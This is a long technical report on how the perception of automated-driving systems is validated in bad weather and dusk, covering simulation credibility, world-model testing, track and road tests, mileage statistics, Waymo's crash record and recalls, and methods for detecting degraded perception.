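| Criticality | The influence of each tool on the system and the harm a wrong result could do | The lidar rain model needs a full assessment |
| Verification | Checks of the code, of numerical errors and of sensitivity to each parameter | Whether drop size or road reflectance shifts the detection distance more |
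| Validation | Comparisons of virtual and physical results against a threshold | Detection rate, detection distance, start of braking |
| Uncertainty | The combined effect of doubtful data, parameters and model structure | A safety margin on the detection distance |

The manufacturer gathers all this in a "simulation handbook" and maintains it for as long as the toolchain is in use. The assessor audits the handbook and may test the complete toolchain. If the virtual results do not match the physical ones closely enough, the assessor may ask for virtual or physical tests to be repeated.

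Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether they are the right equations. A fog model that accurately calculates exp(−3R/V) for the lidar would pass verification, although the correct expression for the laser is exp(−6R/V). Only a comparison with real lidar data would reveal the mistake. The annex lets manufacturers validate the sensor model, the vehicle model and the complete chain separately or together. A perception claim requires validating at least the sensor and environment together, because rain is part of the environment and its effects appear in the sensor.

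The last row of the table bears most directly on safety. Suppose matched runs show that the simulated car detects pedestrians 4 metres too early on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A cautious manufacturer could subtract the average error plus two standard deviations, or 10 metres, from each simulated detection distance. A detection at 38 metres would then count as one at 28 metres. The taxi needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, so a pass with about 7 metres to spare becomes a failure. The annex calls for margins of this kind but does not specify their size.

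The annex also leaves other central choices to the manufacturer, including the validation scenarios and the correlation threshold. Every simulator is validated in some scenarios and then used in others, and the annex calls for enough validation scenarios to give confidence in the rest. How many are enough is a matter of judgement. The annex also recommends that assessors not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's expertise with their own. This is understandable in a rule for systems that a driver supervises, but an assessor has good reason to be more demanding when nobody is watching the road.

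The procedure can also succeed without testing perception. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, combines a qualified model with physical checks but allows idealised perception, in which the software is given the pedestrian's true position. The toolchain may be credible for braking and steering, but readers of the certificate need to know that the test did not check whether the car would detect anyone.

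Regulators have yet to settle the hardest parts of virtual testing. France reported on a UN workshop, held on 7 May 2026 with up to 55 participants, about virtual testing in vehicle rules generally. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a majority wanted to build on the new automated-driving regulation, but the definitions, credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and auditors' skills still needed agreement. A later entry on GlobalAutoRegs again lists credibility levels and safety margins as outstanding, along with the qualifications of authorities and their technical services. In October the European Commission presented an outlook on the credibility and testing provisions for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of it lists the generation of evidence among the items that need further work.

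### World models as test environments

Developers promote world models as a way to overcome the limits of hand-built simulated streets. In 2023, the British company Wayve presented GAIA-1, which generated camera video. In February 2026, Waymo announced a more ambitious model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, Genie 3. According to Waymo, the model produces camera and lidar data together, responds to driving actions and text prompts, and can create events that the company's fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

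Generative simulators are appealing because they can produce hazards that other simulators don't model. But the more unusual the event, the harder it is to check that the simulated sensor data is realistic. Engineers can compare generated lidar points for an ordinary crossing with thousands of real recordings. If the fleet has never recorded an elephant, they have nothing to compare a generated one with. Such a test can usefully reveal that the car responds badly to a strange situation, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it responds well.

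*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that a learned simulator may match recorded drives closely but still go wrong once the car under test leaves the recorded path. The study suggests testing the simulator on new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors, using data it was not trained on. Agreement between sensors is especially important in a perception test. If a generated pedestrian is 40 metres away in the camera image but 43 metres away in the lidar data, a model that fuses the two may fail for a reason that would never occur on the road.

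In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose rules for deciding when generated runs count as evidence. They treat a scenario in a world model as a family of possible runs, because what happens depends on how the car behaves. For each family, they distinguish between the conditions testers requested, those the simulator produced, and those supported by valid runs. A run is valid if it is plausible, relevant to the system under test, and neither a duplicate nor an artefact of the generator.

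Suppose a tester requests 20 combinations of light, rain and pedestrian behaviour from a world model. The model generates 16 of them, plus four that the tester didn't request. After the tester removes artefacts and duplicates, valid runs remain for 12 combinations, 11 of which were on the original list.

requested to realised = 16/20 = 80%

realised to valid = 12/20 = 60%

valid coverage of the request = 11/20 = 55%

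A report based on prompt counts would give a figure of 100 per cent. The proposal uses a precision score for failures, which is the number of valid failures divided by the total number of valid failures and rejected cases. With 30 valid failures and 20 rejected cases, the precision is 60 per cent.

Cui and colleagues tried the scheme on DriveArena, a closed-loop platform that generates images as the car drives. They tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, using six kinds of prompt and two run lengths, for a total of 360 requests. The platform fully realised 304 requests and partly realised the other 56, or 16 per cent. On a separate set of routes, it fully realised 74 of 80. These figures support the basic argument that requesting a test does not prove it was carried out as requested. They cover only one platform, and a fully realised run still has to pass the validity check.

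The proposal also lets testers stop once recent runs add almost no valid coverage and no new kinds of failure, the estimated failure probability has a narrow enough uncertainty interval, artefacts are rare, and no required combination is missing. The tester chooses all the tolerances, and loose ones can end testing early. By the zero-failure bound, 100 independent runs without a new kind of failure are still compatible with a 3 per cent chance of finding one in the next run. A world model with little variety would also meet these conditions sooner than a more varied one, because it runs out of new situations faster.

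In perception testing, the validity label is the hardest part to get right. If a generated pedestrian in the rain is faint and slightly distorted and the model does not detect them, the reviewer has to decide whether the detector is weak or the generator rendered the pedestrian badly. Pedestrians in real rain can look faint and distorted too, so rejecting every odd-looking miss would discard real weaknesses along with the artefacts, while accepting them all would fill the report with false alarms. The reviewer could run the same model on real recordings of people who are about equally hard to make out, but this requires the bad-weather recordings that the simulator was supposed to replace.

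## Track tests, road miles and crash statistics

On a test track, testers can stage hazards for a real car with real sensors, which removes much of the reality gap. For the city taxi, they can pull a dummy in a dark coat off a kerb 40 metres ahead at dusk, wet the road with sprinklers and repeat the run as often as they like. They also know where the dummy was at every moment, which gives them very accurate ground truth.

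Track tests are best for measuring how much one condition changes a model's performance. Suppose the model first detects the dummy at an average of 38 metres in ten dry runs and 31 metres in ten wet runs, with a standard deviation of 3 metres in each set. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 10 metres, so twenty runs are enough to show that rain shortens the detection distance. Mahin and colleagues could not isolate the weather this way, because their rainy images came from different streets and cameras.

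Twenty runs are far too few to reveal rare misses, and further runs add less evidence than the same number of varied runs would, because each repeats the same dummy, coat and kerb. Dummies have roughly a person's shape and radar reflection, but they move stiffly and often ride on a low platform. The network that Burton and colleagues examined relied heavily on legs, so a similar model may respond differently to a dummy than to a person. Manufacturers can also tune their models to a dummy if they know an assessor will use it.

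### Artificial rain and fog

Sprinklers can deliver a chosen number of millimetres of rain an hour, but the effect on the sensors also depends on the size and speed of the drops. In natural rain, a 2-millimetre drop falls at about 6.5 metres per second. If the drop starts from rest at a nozzle 3 metres above the ground, it is falling at only about 4.6 metres per second when it passes a camera 1.5 metres below the nozzle. Because the drops are slower, the air in front of the camera holds about 40 per cent more water than in natural rain at the same rainfall rate. This makes the test harder than real rain, and nozzles that produce unnaturally fine or coarse drops also change its difficulty.

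The main difficulty with fog tests is space. A chamber 30 metres long is too short for a pedestrian 40 metres away, let alone a car approaching at 50 km/h. Testers could instead place the pedestrian at 20 metres and thicken the fog to reduce visibility from 100 to 50 metres. By the formula for contrast in fog, the camera image keeps 30 per cent of its contrast in both cases. But at 20 metres the pedestrian is twice as tall in the image, and the lidar places about four times as many points on them, so a model that passes may still fail at 40 metres. Chambers are more useful for checking simulators, because engineers can compare simulated and measured echoes at a known visibility.

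### Supervised driving and disengagements

Tests on public roads include real rain and real pedestrians, but testers can't control either. Companies usually begin with a trained driver who supervises the ADS and takes over when necessary. Engineers call such a takeover a disengagement, and people often rank companies by miles between disengagements, using the annual reports California introduced for road tests.

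The ranking depends heavily on the route. A car that covers 10,000 miles in a city centre with 20 disengagements has one every 500 miles. If the same car then covers 90,000 miles on quiet motorways with ten more, its overall rate improves to about one every 3,300 miles, although the software has not changed. The ranking also depends on company policy. Drivers told to take over at the first sign of doubt will record more disengagements than drivers told to wait, so the more cautious company looks worse.

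Disengagements are an even poorer measure of perception, because drivers react to what the car does. If the model misses a person waiting on the pavement, the car drives on as it should and the driver has no reason to intervene. If the driver brakes for someone at dusk, nobody knows whether the model would have detected that person half a second later. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the credibility of the result depends on the simulator.

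The recordings are more useful than the count. Once a pedestrian is 15 metres away and clearly visible, software can trace them back through earlier frames to find when the model could first have detected them. This reveals many late detections without manual labelling, but it misses pedestrians who never become clear enough for the software to recognise.

### Running a new model silently

A company with a large fleet can install a new model that receives the same sensor data as the current one but has no control over the car. Engineers call this silent running or shadow mode. The car uploads data from moments when the two models' outputs differ, or when a human driver brakes although the new model detects nothing to brake for.

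Suppose the fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians. The current model misses 100 of them and the new model misses 60, including 40 that the current model also misses. The models' outputs therefore differ for 80 pedestrians, 60 detected only by the new model and 20 detected only by the current one. Reviewers who examine these 80 cases will correctly conclude that the new model misses 40 fewer people. They will not find the 40 pedestrians missed by both models, who make up two thirds of those the new model misses.

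The number of pedestrians that both models miss can be estimated statistically only if the models make their errors independently. Assuming independence here gives an estimate of 60 × 20 / 99,880, or about 0.01 pedestrians, when the true number is 40. Models that share training data and a wet camera lens are likely to miss the same people. Silent running is therefore an efficient way to find out whether an update has made perception worse, but it doesn't reliably measure how good perception is overall.

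### 275 million miles without a death

When a company removes the supervising driver, crashes become direct evidence of how safely the whole system drives. The worst ones are rare, so this evidence accumulates slowly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They compared them with human drivers in the United States, where the fatality rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Applied to miles instead of encounters, the zero-failure bound gives

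miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

Driving about 275 million miles without a death would show only that automated cars are probably no worse than the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person dies on the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles, and they conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

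Supporting the same limit for a single condition requires even more driving. If dusk in the rain accounts for 1 per cent of a fleet's miles, the company would have to drive 27.5 billion miles in total to support the limit for that condition. The calculation also assumes that the car does not change, so it is unclear whether miles driven before a software update still count.

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the formula. The formula applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving these cars, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

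### Getting more evidence from fewer miles

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) assesses ten ways of reducing the test distance. Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the work at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The paper starts from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, such as missed detections. An example in the standard sets the test distance at −ln(α)/A, where A is the accepted rate of harm and α is the permitted chance that an unacceptable system passes. The same formula gives the 275 million miles. The example uses a confidence of only 67 per cent, and raising that to 99 per cent would more than quadruple the distance.

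One way to shorten the test is to count errors instead of injuries, since most errors do no harm. The permitted rate of missed detections is then

permitted misses per mile = accepted harm per mile / [P(danger | miss) × P(collision | danger) × P(serious injury | collision)]

Suppose society accepts one serious injury in 100 million miles. If one miss in ten creates a dangerous situation, one such situation in five ends in a collision and one collision in five causes a serious injury, the car can miss one pedestrian every 400,000 miles and stay within that limit. Demonstrating this takes 1.2 million miles without a miss, instead of 300 million without a serious injury. The lower figure holds only if the three probabilities are right for the car and conditions being tested. They may be much higher at dusk in the rain, when the car has less grip and other people are less likely to see the pedestrian.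 Testers also need a reliable way to find the misses.

Testing redundant sensors separately can save even more, provided that they fail independently. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if half of each sensor's misses occur in the 1 per cent of encounters that take place at dusk in the rain, each sensor misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in those conditions. Both then miss the same person about once in 40,000 encounters overall, 25 times as often as if their errors were unrelated. Betschinske and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse shared causes of failure before using this method.

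Other methods change the rules for stopping a test. A car exactly at the limit of acceptability has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but almost a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts if its developer may start again after failing. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing in advance the distance at which the developer may stop for each possible number of failures. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this flexibility is the main benefit. At 99 per cent confidence, the shortest possible sequential test can be shorter than ISO's only if the developer accepts a test that fails adequate systems more than 92 per cent of the time.

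Developers could also choose difficult routes, such as unlit streets in rainy regions, and correct for that choice with importance sampling, as in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this for real test drives, where far more conditions vary than in a simulator. They conclude that every method has gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none can fully replace driving on the road. They describe their ratings as subjective, but their conclusion is convincing because the largest reductions in test driving depend on assumptions that themselves need a lot of evidence.

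### What prior knowledge can add

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the assessor needs the same 275 million miles as before. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to very low rates, 176 million are enough. Because this difference comes entirely from the prior, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to build in other knowledge.

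Conservative Bayesian inference avoids specifying a whole distribution. The assessor states only one belief, for instance that there is a probability θ that the true fatality rate is no higher than ε, a value well below the limit A. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. The rate is either exactly ε or only just above A. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

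θ × exp(−εn) / [θ × exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) × exp(−An)]

Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that an automated vehicle's rate is no more than a tenth of that, 76 million miles without a death are enough to make the assessor 95 per cent sure that it is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent sure needs 300 million miles, more than the original calculation required.

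The method therefore helps only an assessor who already has strong grounds for confidence from sources other than the test miles. The record of an earlier version of the software may not provide those grounds, since even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour substantially, as Betschinske and colleagues warn.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate one from the other. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters in which the time to collision falls below one second, and in 100 of them it falls below half a second. Analysts fit a curve to these values and extend it to zero, where a collision occurs. If y is the amount by which an encounter falls short of one second, the usual curve is

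P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. Curves with different values of ξ can match both counts exactly and still predict very different numbers of collisions: ten when ξ is close to zero, about 35 when ξ = 0.5, and none when ξ = −0.5. Analysts can use all the recorded times to narrow down the shape, but few of those times are close to zero, where the shape matters most.

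The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that follows others too closely, but it can fail when the perception model never detects a pedestrian. The car then does not brake, and the milder encounters may have given no sign that this could happen. The car's log may also omit near misses with people it failed to detect. Betschinske and colleagues rate the threats to the method's validity from low to high, depending on how analysts apply it.

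### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a detailed comparison with human drivers. Its own page compares its crashes with police records from the same counties, adjusted to the parts of each city where its cars drive. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, released an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. A third comparison, by the reinsurer Swiss Re working with Waymo, used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results.

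| | Waymo's own page | IIHS | Swiss Re and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 25.3 million |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location and, for injuries, underreporting | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Insurance claims |
| Main result | 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (95% interval 60–75%) | 88% fewer property-damage claims |
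| Severe outcomes | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse | 81% fewer injury crashes (68–89%) | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |

Companies report scratches that no private driver would report to the police, so Teoh and colleagues had to filter the companies' reports before comparing them with human drivers' crashes. They read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. About 22 per cent met this test, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

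The finding that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is well supported, since two kinds of data support it. Waymo's page and the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues both compare Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA with police records, while the Swiss Re study uses insurance claims. The exact percentages are less certain. Waymo's page puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS analysis puts it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, while the IIHS figure covers a much wider area that includes Oakland. The IIHS analysis puts Waymo's overall crash reduction at only 35 per cent in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure.

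Small counts also make crash statistics uncertain. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if that benchmark is exactly right, chance variation means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

Some of the advantage in injuries arises because many of the cars were empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang's preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares types of crashes rather than their rates, estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82 per cent less frequent. This is a good answer for overall crash rates.

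Operators write the crash reports themselves, and their wording can also influence the results. Jang had a language model classify the reports and compared its answers with separate data on which part of each vehicle was hit. Those data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model agreed in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the operators describe events. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, some of which were heavily redacted.

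A comparison with average drivers is a modest test. Teoh and colleagues point out that passing it does not make a system "safe", and Streetsblog USA calls the human standard "way too low".

Future analyses will include fewer minor collisions because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) proposes to renew the reporting scheme with streamlined requirements. This spares analysts much of the sorting that Teoh and colleagues had to do, but it also removes useful evidence, since a light touch against a post can reveal the same perception error as a serious crash. About 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

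### Rare conditions in a favourable total

Phoenix and Los Angeles, two cities with little rain, account for 59 per cent of Waymo's miles. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS one includes motorways.

Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS analysis happened on wet roads, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many miles the cars drove on them. If wet roads made up 5 per cent of the miles, the crash rate there was about 0.8 per million miles, which is lower than on dry roads. If they made up 1 per cent, the rate was about 4 per million, or three times as high as on dry roads. With only two crashes, either estimate would also have a very wide confidence interval. Crashes in the dark are hard to interpret for the same reason. They accounted for 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes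 and 27 per cent of those involving human drivers, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

Jang, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) do report a result for dusk. They compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. In most matched situations the automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to have an accident, but at dawn or dusk they were 5.25 times as likely to have one. The study mixes driverless cars with driver assistance, so the figure is not specific to Waymo, and it does not identify perception as the cause. The result is still a good reason to ask operators for their mileage by light level.

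Rare types of road user present a similar problem. The IIHS sample contains only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. The resulting crash rate is 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. Waymo's longer record is much more informative. It contains nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark, and seven involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. However, these totals combine all weather and light conditions.

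Even an accurate crash rate for pedestrians would not show how often the perception model misses them. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph and meet ten pedestrians an hour, they have had about 180 million encounters in 271.3 million miles, and seven injury crashes amount to one per 26 million encounters. If all seven resulted from missed detections, and one miss in 1,000 leads to an injury, the model misses one pedestrian in 26,000. If only one miss in 100,000 leads to an injury, it misses one in 260. The crash rate is the same in both cases because it depends on both how often the model misses pedestrians and how often a miss leads to an injury.

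Cautious driving can make up for many late detections, and remote staff can make up for other errors. Waymo's cars can request a human agent's help in understanding an unusual scene, and if the agent identifies an object that the model could not, the crash record does not show the model's failure. The crash rate therefore describes the car together with its human support, and a perception model with the same weaknesses could lead to more crashes in a car that drives faster or has no remote support.

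A crash is not necessarily evidence of a perception error. In early 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. The crash counts as one pedestrian injury in the statistics, whether the perception model detected the child late or as early as any sensor could have.

### Recalls of driverless cars

A recall shows a specific weakness that a low crash rate can hide. Waymo has recalled its cars several times because of how they handled particular objects or situations.

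| Date | Cars | Hazard | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole | One car hit a pole in a Phoenix alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Several cars had minor collisions with them |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Stopped school buses | Cars drove past while children could be crossing |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads | Cars could slow down and then drive into the water |
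| June 2026 | Over 3,800 | Motorway construction zones | Cars drove past signs closing the ramp |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed motorway lanes; police hand signals | Cars entered the lanes, or did not stay stopped for an officer |

The known causes of the events in the table vary, and not all of them are missed detections. Waymo said that in the pole crash its software had given the pole a low damage score and its map lacked the hard edge of the alley. The software had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, so a test that counted detected objects would have recorded a success.

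Waymo's cars also failed to respond properly to flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car met an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* adds that this was in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that the software might let the car "slow and then drive into standing water", so the car could detect the water but did not reliably stop.

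Perception may still have contributed, because detecting water is easier than judging its depth. A puddle and a flooded underpass can have the same reflective surface, and neither camera nor lidar reliably measures how deep the water is. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes the opposite error a few weeks later, when a Waymo car stopped in front of water and blocked traffic while human drivers in the next lane drove through. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict driving in intense rain and in places prone to flash floods, which makes the cars safer by shrinking the ODD but does not improve their ability to judge the water's depth.

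Chains and gates are more likely to involve perception. A chain across a driveway is thin, so it returns few lidar points and occupies few pixels. It also belongs to none of the usual object classes, so a benchmark for cars, cyclists and pedestrians would not have tested it. A car may pass a school bus because it failed to recognise the extended stop sign, or because it recognised the sign and wrongly decided that it could go, and its behaviour alone does not show which. Developers would need more training data in the first case and a different driving rule in the second.

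CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports several cases in which cars passed ramp-closure signs, and Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, attributes the problem to software. Here too, neither article establishes whether the cars failed to read the signs or failed to act on them. By the end of November, Waymo had issued another recall over closed motorway lanes, so the earlier one had evidently not resolved every case. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the later recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars.

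According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California had barred Waymo from the state's motorways a few days before the filings. The ban followed three separate occasions when cars drove into construction zones, and a fourth incident in which a car tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Department of Motor Vehicles called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes, so these failures would not have raised its crash rate even if the published comparisons had included motorways.

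## Detecting conditions in which perception is degraded

Waymo's first remedy for flooded roads was to keep its cars out of intense rain. This limit protects people only if the car, or someone responsible for it, detects that the rain has become intense. Otherwise the car keeps driving in conditions for which its developer has made no safety claim. Timely detection can be hard even with perfect instruments. For example, the city taxi's ODD ends at 7.6 millimetres of rain an hour, averaged over one minute. If a cloudburst of 40 millimetres an hour begins suddenly, the average takes about eleven seconds to pass the limit, and the rain may blur the camera image well before that.

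Developers add degradation detection, a function that identifies when sensors or perception have become unreliable and triggers a warning or a fallback. It must handle four problems, each of which can occur without the others.

| Problem | Example in which it occurs alone |
|---|---|
| The car leaves its ODD | The taxi turns onto a motorway on a clear morning. Its sensors are clean, its training data included motorways, and the model detects every vehicle with high confidence |
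| A sensor is blocked or blinded | Mud covers a third of a side camera on a dry street inside the ODD. The training data included partly covered images, and the model detects everything in the visible part with high confidence |
| The input is unfamiliar | A person dressed as a giant bottle crosses the street at noon. The training data contained nothing similar, and the model reports a post with high confidence |
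| The output is uncertain | A figure stands half hidden behind a parked car. The training data included many such scenes, but the model gives "pedestrian" and "litter bin" almost equal scores |

A car that monitored only its ODD limits would not raise an alarm in the last three cases. The right response also differs from case to case. The taxi should leave the motorway or stop, clean the muddy camera, and keep well away from the costume. For the half-hidden figure, it may be enough to slow down until the next few frames give a clearer answer.

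### Methods of detecting degradation

The simplest checks examine the sensors. Software can measure how sharp a camera image is, how many pixels glare has saturated, and whether a patch of the image stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. A lidar can count how many of its pulses return. Engineers can verify these checks as they would ordinary software, but the checks measure the sensor's state, not its effect on the model. Dirt on the lens can hide a child on the pavement, for example, but is harmless if it covers only sky.

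Blocked cameras contributed to two crashes involving Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a car at low speed while its user supervises from outside. According to Yanni India News' *Tesla's Smart Summon Racked Up 97 Crashes* (2026), snow had covered the cameras, both cars hit parked vehicles, and neither user pressed stop. Tesla later issued an update to improve detection of blocked cameras.

Visibility estimation measures the air in front of the car. Contrast in fog falls exponentially with distance, so software can calculate the visibility V by comparing contrast at two distances. If lane markings at distance R₁ have contrast C₁ and similar markings at a greater distance R₂ have contrast C₂, then

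V = 3 × (R₂ − R₁) / ln(C₁/C₂)

If markings at 20 metres have 3.3 times the contrast of markings at 60 metres, visibility is about 100 metres. Thick fog is therefore fairly easy to recognise, but the taxi's ODD ends at a visibility of 500 metres, where the ratio is only 1.27. When visibility drops to 400 metres, the ratio is 1.35, so a 6 per cent difference in wear between the near and far markings could hide the drop. The method also needs markings or other objects whose true contrast the software can assume, and an unlit or snow-covered street may have none.

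Cross-checks compare the outputs of different sensors. If radar registers a moving object 40 metres ahead and the camera model reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. This can reveal a missed detection that no check of the camera alone would find. The software still has to determine which reading to use, because the radar echo may be a false detection, and a cross-check finds nothing if both sensors miss the same pedestrian. Comparing several cameras can reveal dirt on one of them, but it may not reveal fog, which degrades them all at once.

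Out-of-distribution scores measure how much an input differs from the training data. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the network's internal values for an image, x, with their mean μ and covariance Σ over the training images:

score = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For a single internal value, the score is the number of standard deviations between that value and its mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an image with a value of 18 scores 4. The developer sets a threshold above which the car treats an image as unfamiliar. If one ordinary image in 100 scores above the threshold and the model processes ten images a second, the car gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring ten high scores in a row removes most false alarms but delays every genuine alarm by about a second.

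A high novelty score does not mean that the model has made an error. An unusual building can produce one even when the model detects every pedestrian in front of it. The model can also miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk when the image scores low because it resembles thousands of training images.

Calibrated uncertainty uses the model's own confidence scores to detect degraded perception. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often its detections are real, so that, for example, 90 per cent of detections scored 0.9 are real. Testers can check this by grouping detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that are real. But calibration can fail when conditions change. If only 70 per cent of detections scored 0.9 in fog are real, the scores understate how much perception has degraded. A more basic problem is that a pedestrian the model never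 reports has no score. Developers can run several models and look for disagreement but, as with silent running, this does not reveal a person whom all the models miss.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could recognise ODD conditions from a written list without separate training for each one. Ünal and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on 232 concepts, including types of weather, road markings and hard-to-read signs, with ten images of each. Asking GPT-4o to choose from one long list gave a recall of 0.40. Dividing the list among five simulated experts and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.73. In a separate comparison of four models using that method, recall was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.45 for the smaller Molmo. Maverick had the highest recall on weather, at 0.77, but its lead over GPT-4o amounts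 to about six of the 120 weather images.

The test was also easier than driving, because the researchers chose images that showed each concept unambiguously, mostly in daytime. Each image had only one label, so they could not measure false alarms. They did measure them on Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street photographs with more common features. Gemini found 98 per cent of the labelled features, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92 per cent, and 18 per cent of its reports were wrong.

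Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a detector in the car, but good enough to help people audit routes in advance. Newer models may do better. A car would still need the answer quickly, and the best method used more than 24,000 tokens of instructions per image and submitted each image five times.

### Missed alarms, false alarms and warning time

A missed alarm occurs when perception is degraded and the detector does not report it. A false alarm occurs when the detector reports degradation although perception is working well enough. Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the moment the car would reach the hazard.

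Suppose a supervised car enters a dust cloud at 110 km/h with a stationary vehicle somewhere ahead. If the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the car travels 92 metres in that time. It needs another 78 metres to stop at 6 m/s². The alarm must come when the car is at least 170 metres from the other vehicle, which is 5.6 seconds away at 110 km/h. A simple tally of alarms would count one that came a second before impact as a success, so testers should count any alarm that comes too late to use as a missed one.

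Even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones if degradation is rare. Suppose perception is degraded in 1 per cent of driving minutes, and the detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of those minutes and in 1 per cent of the others. In 10,000 minutes there are 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If about half the warnings are unnecessary, drivers may start to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real degradation.

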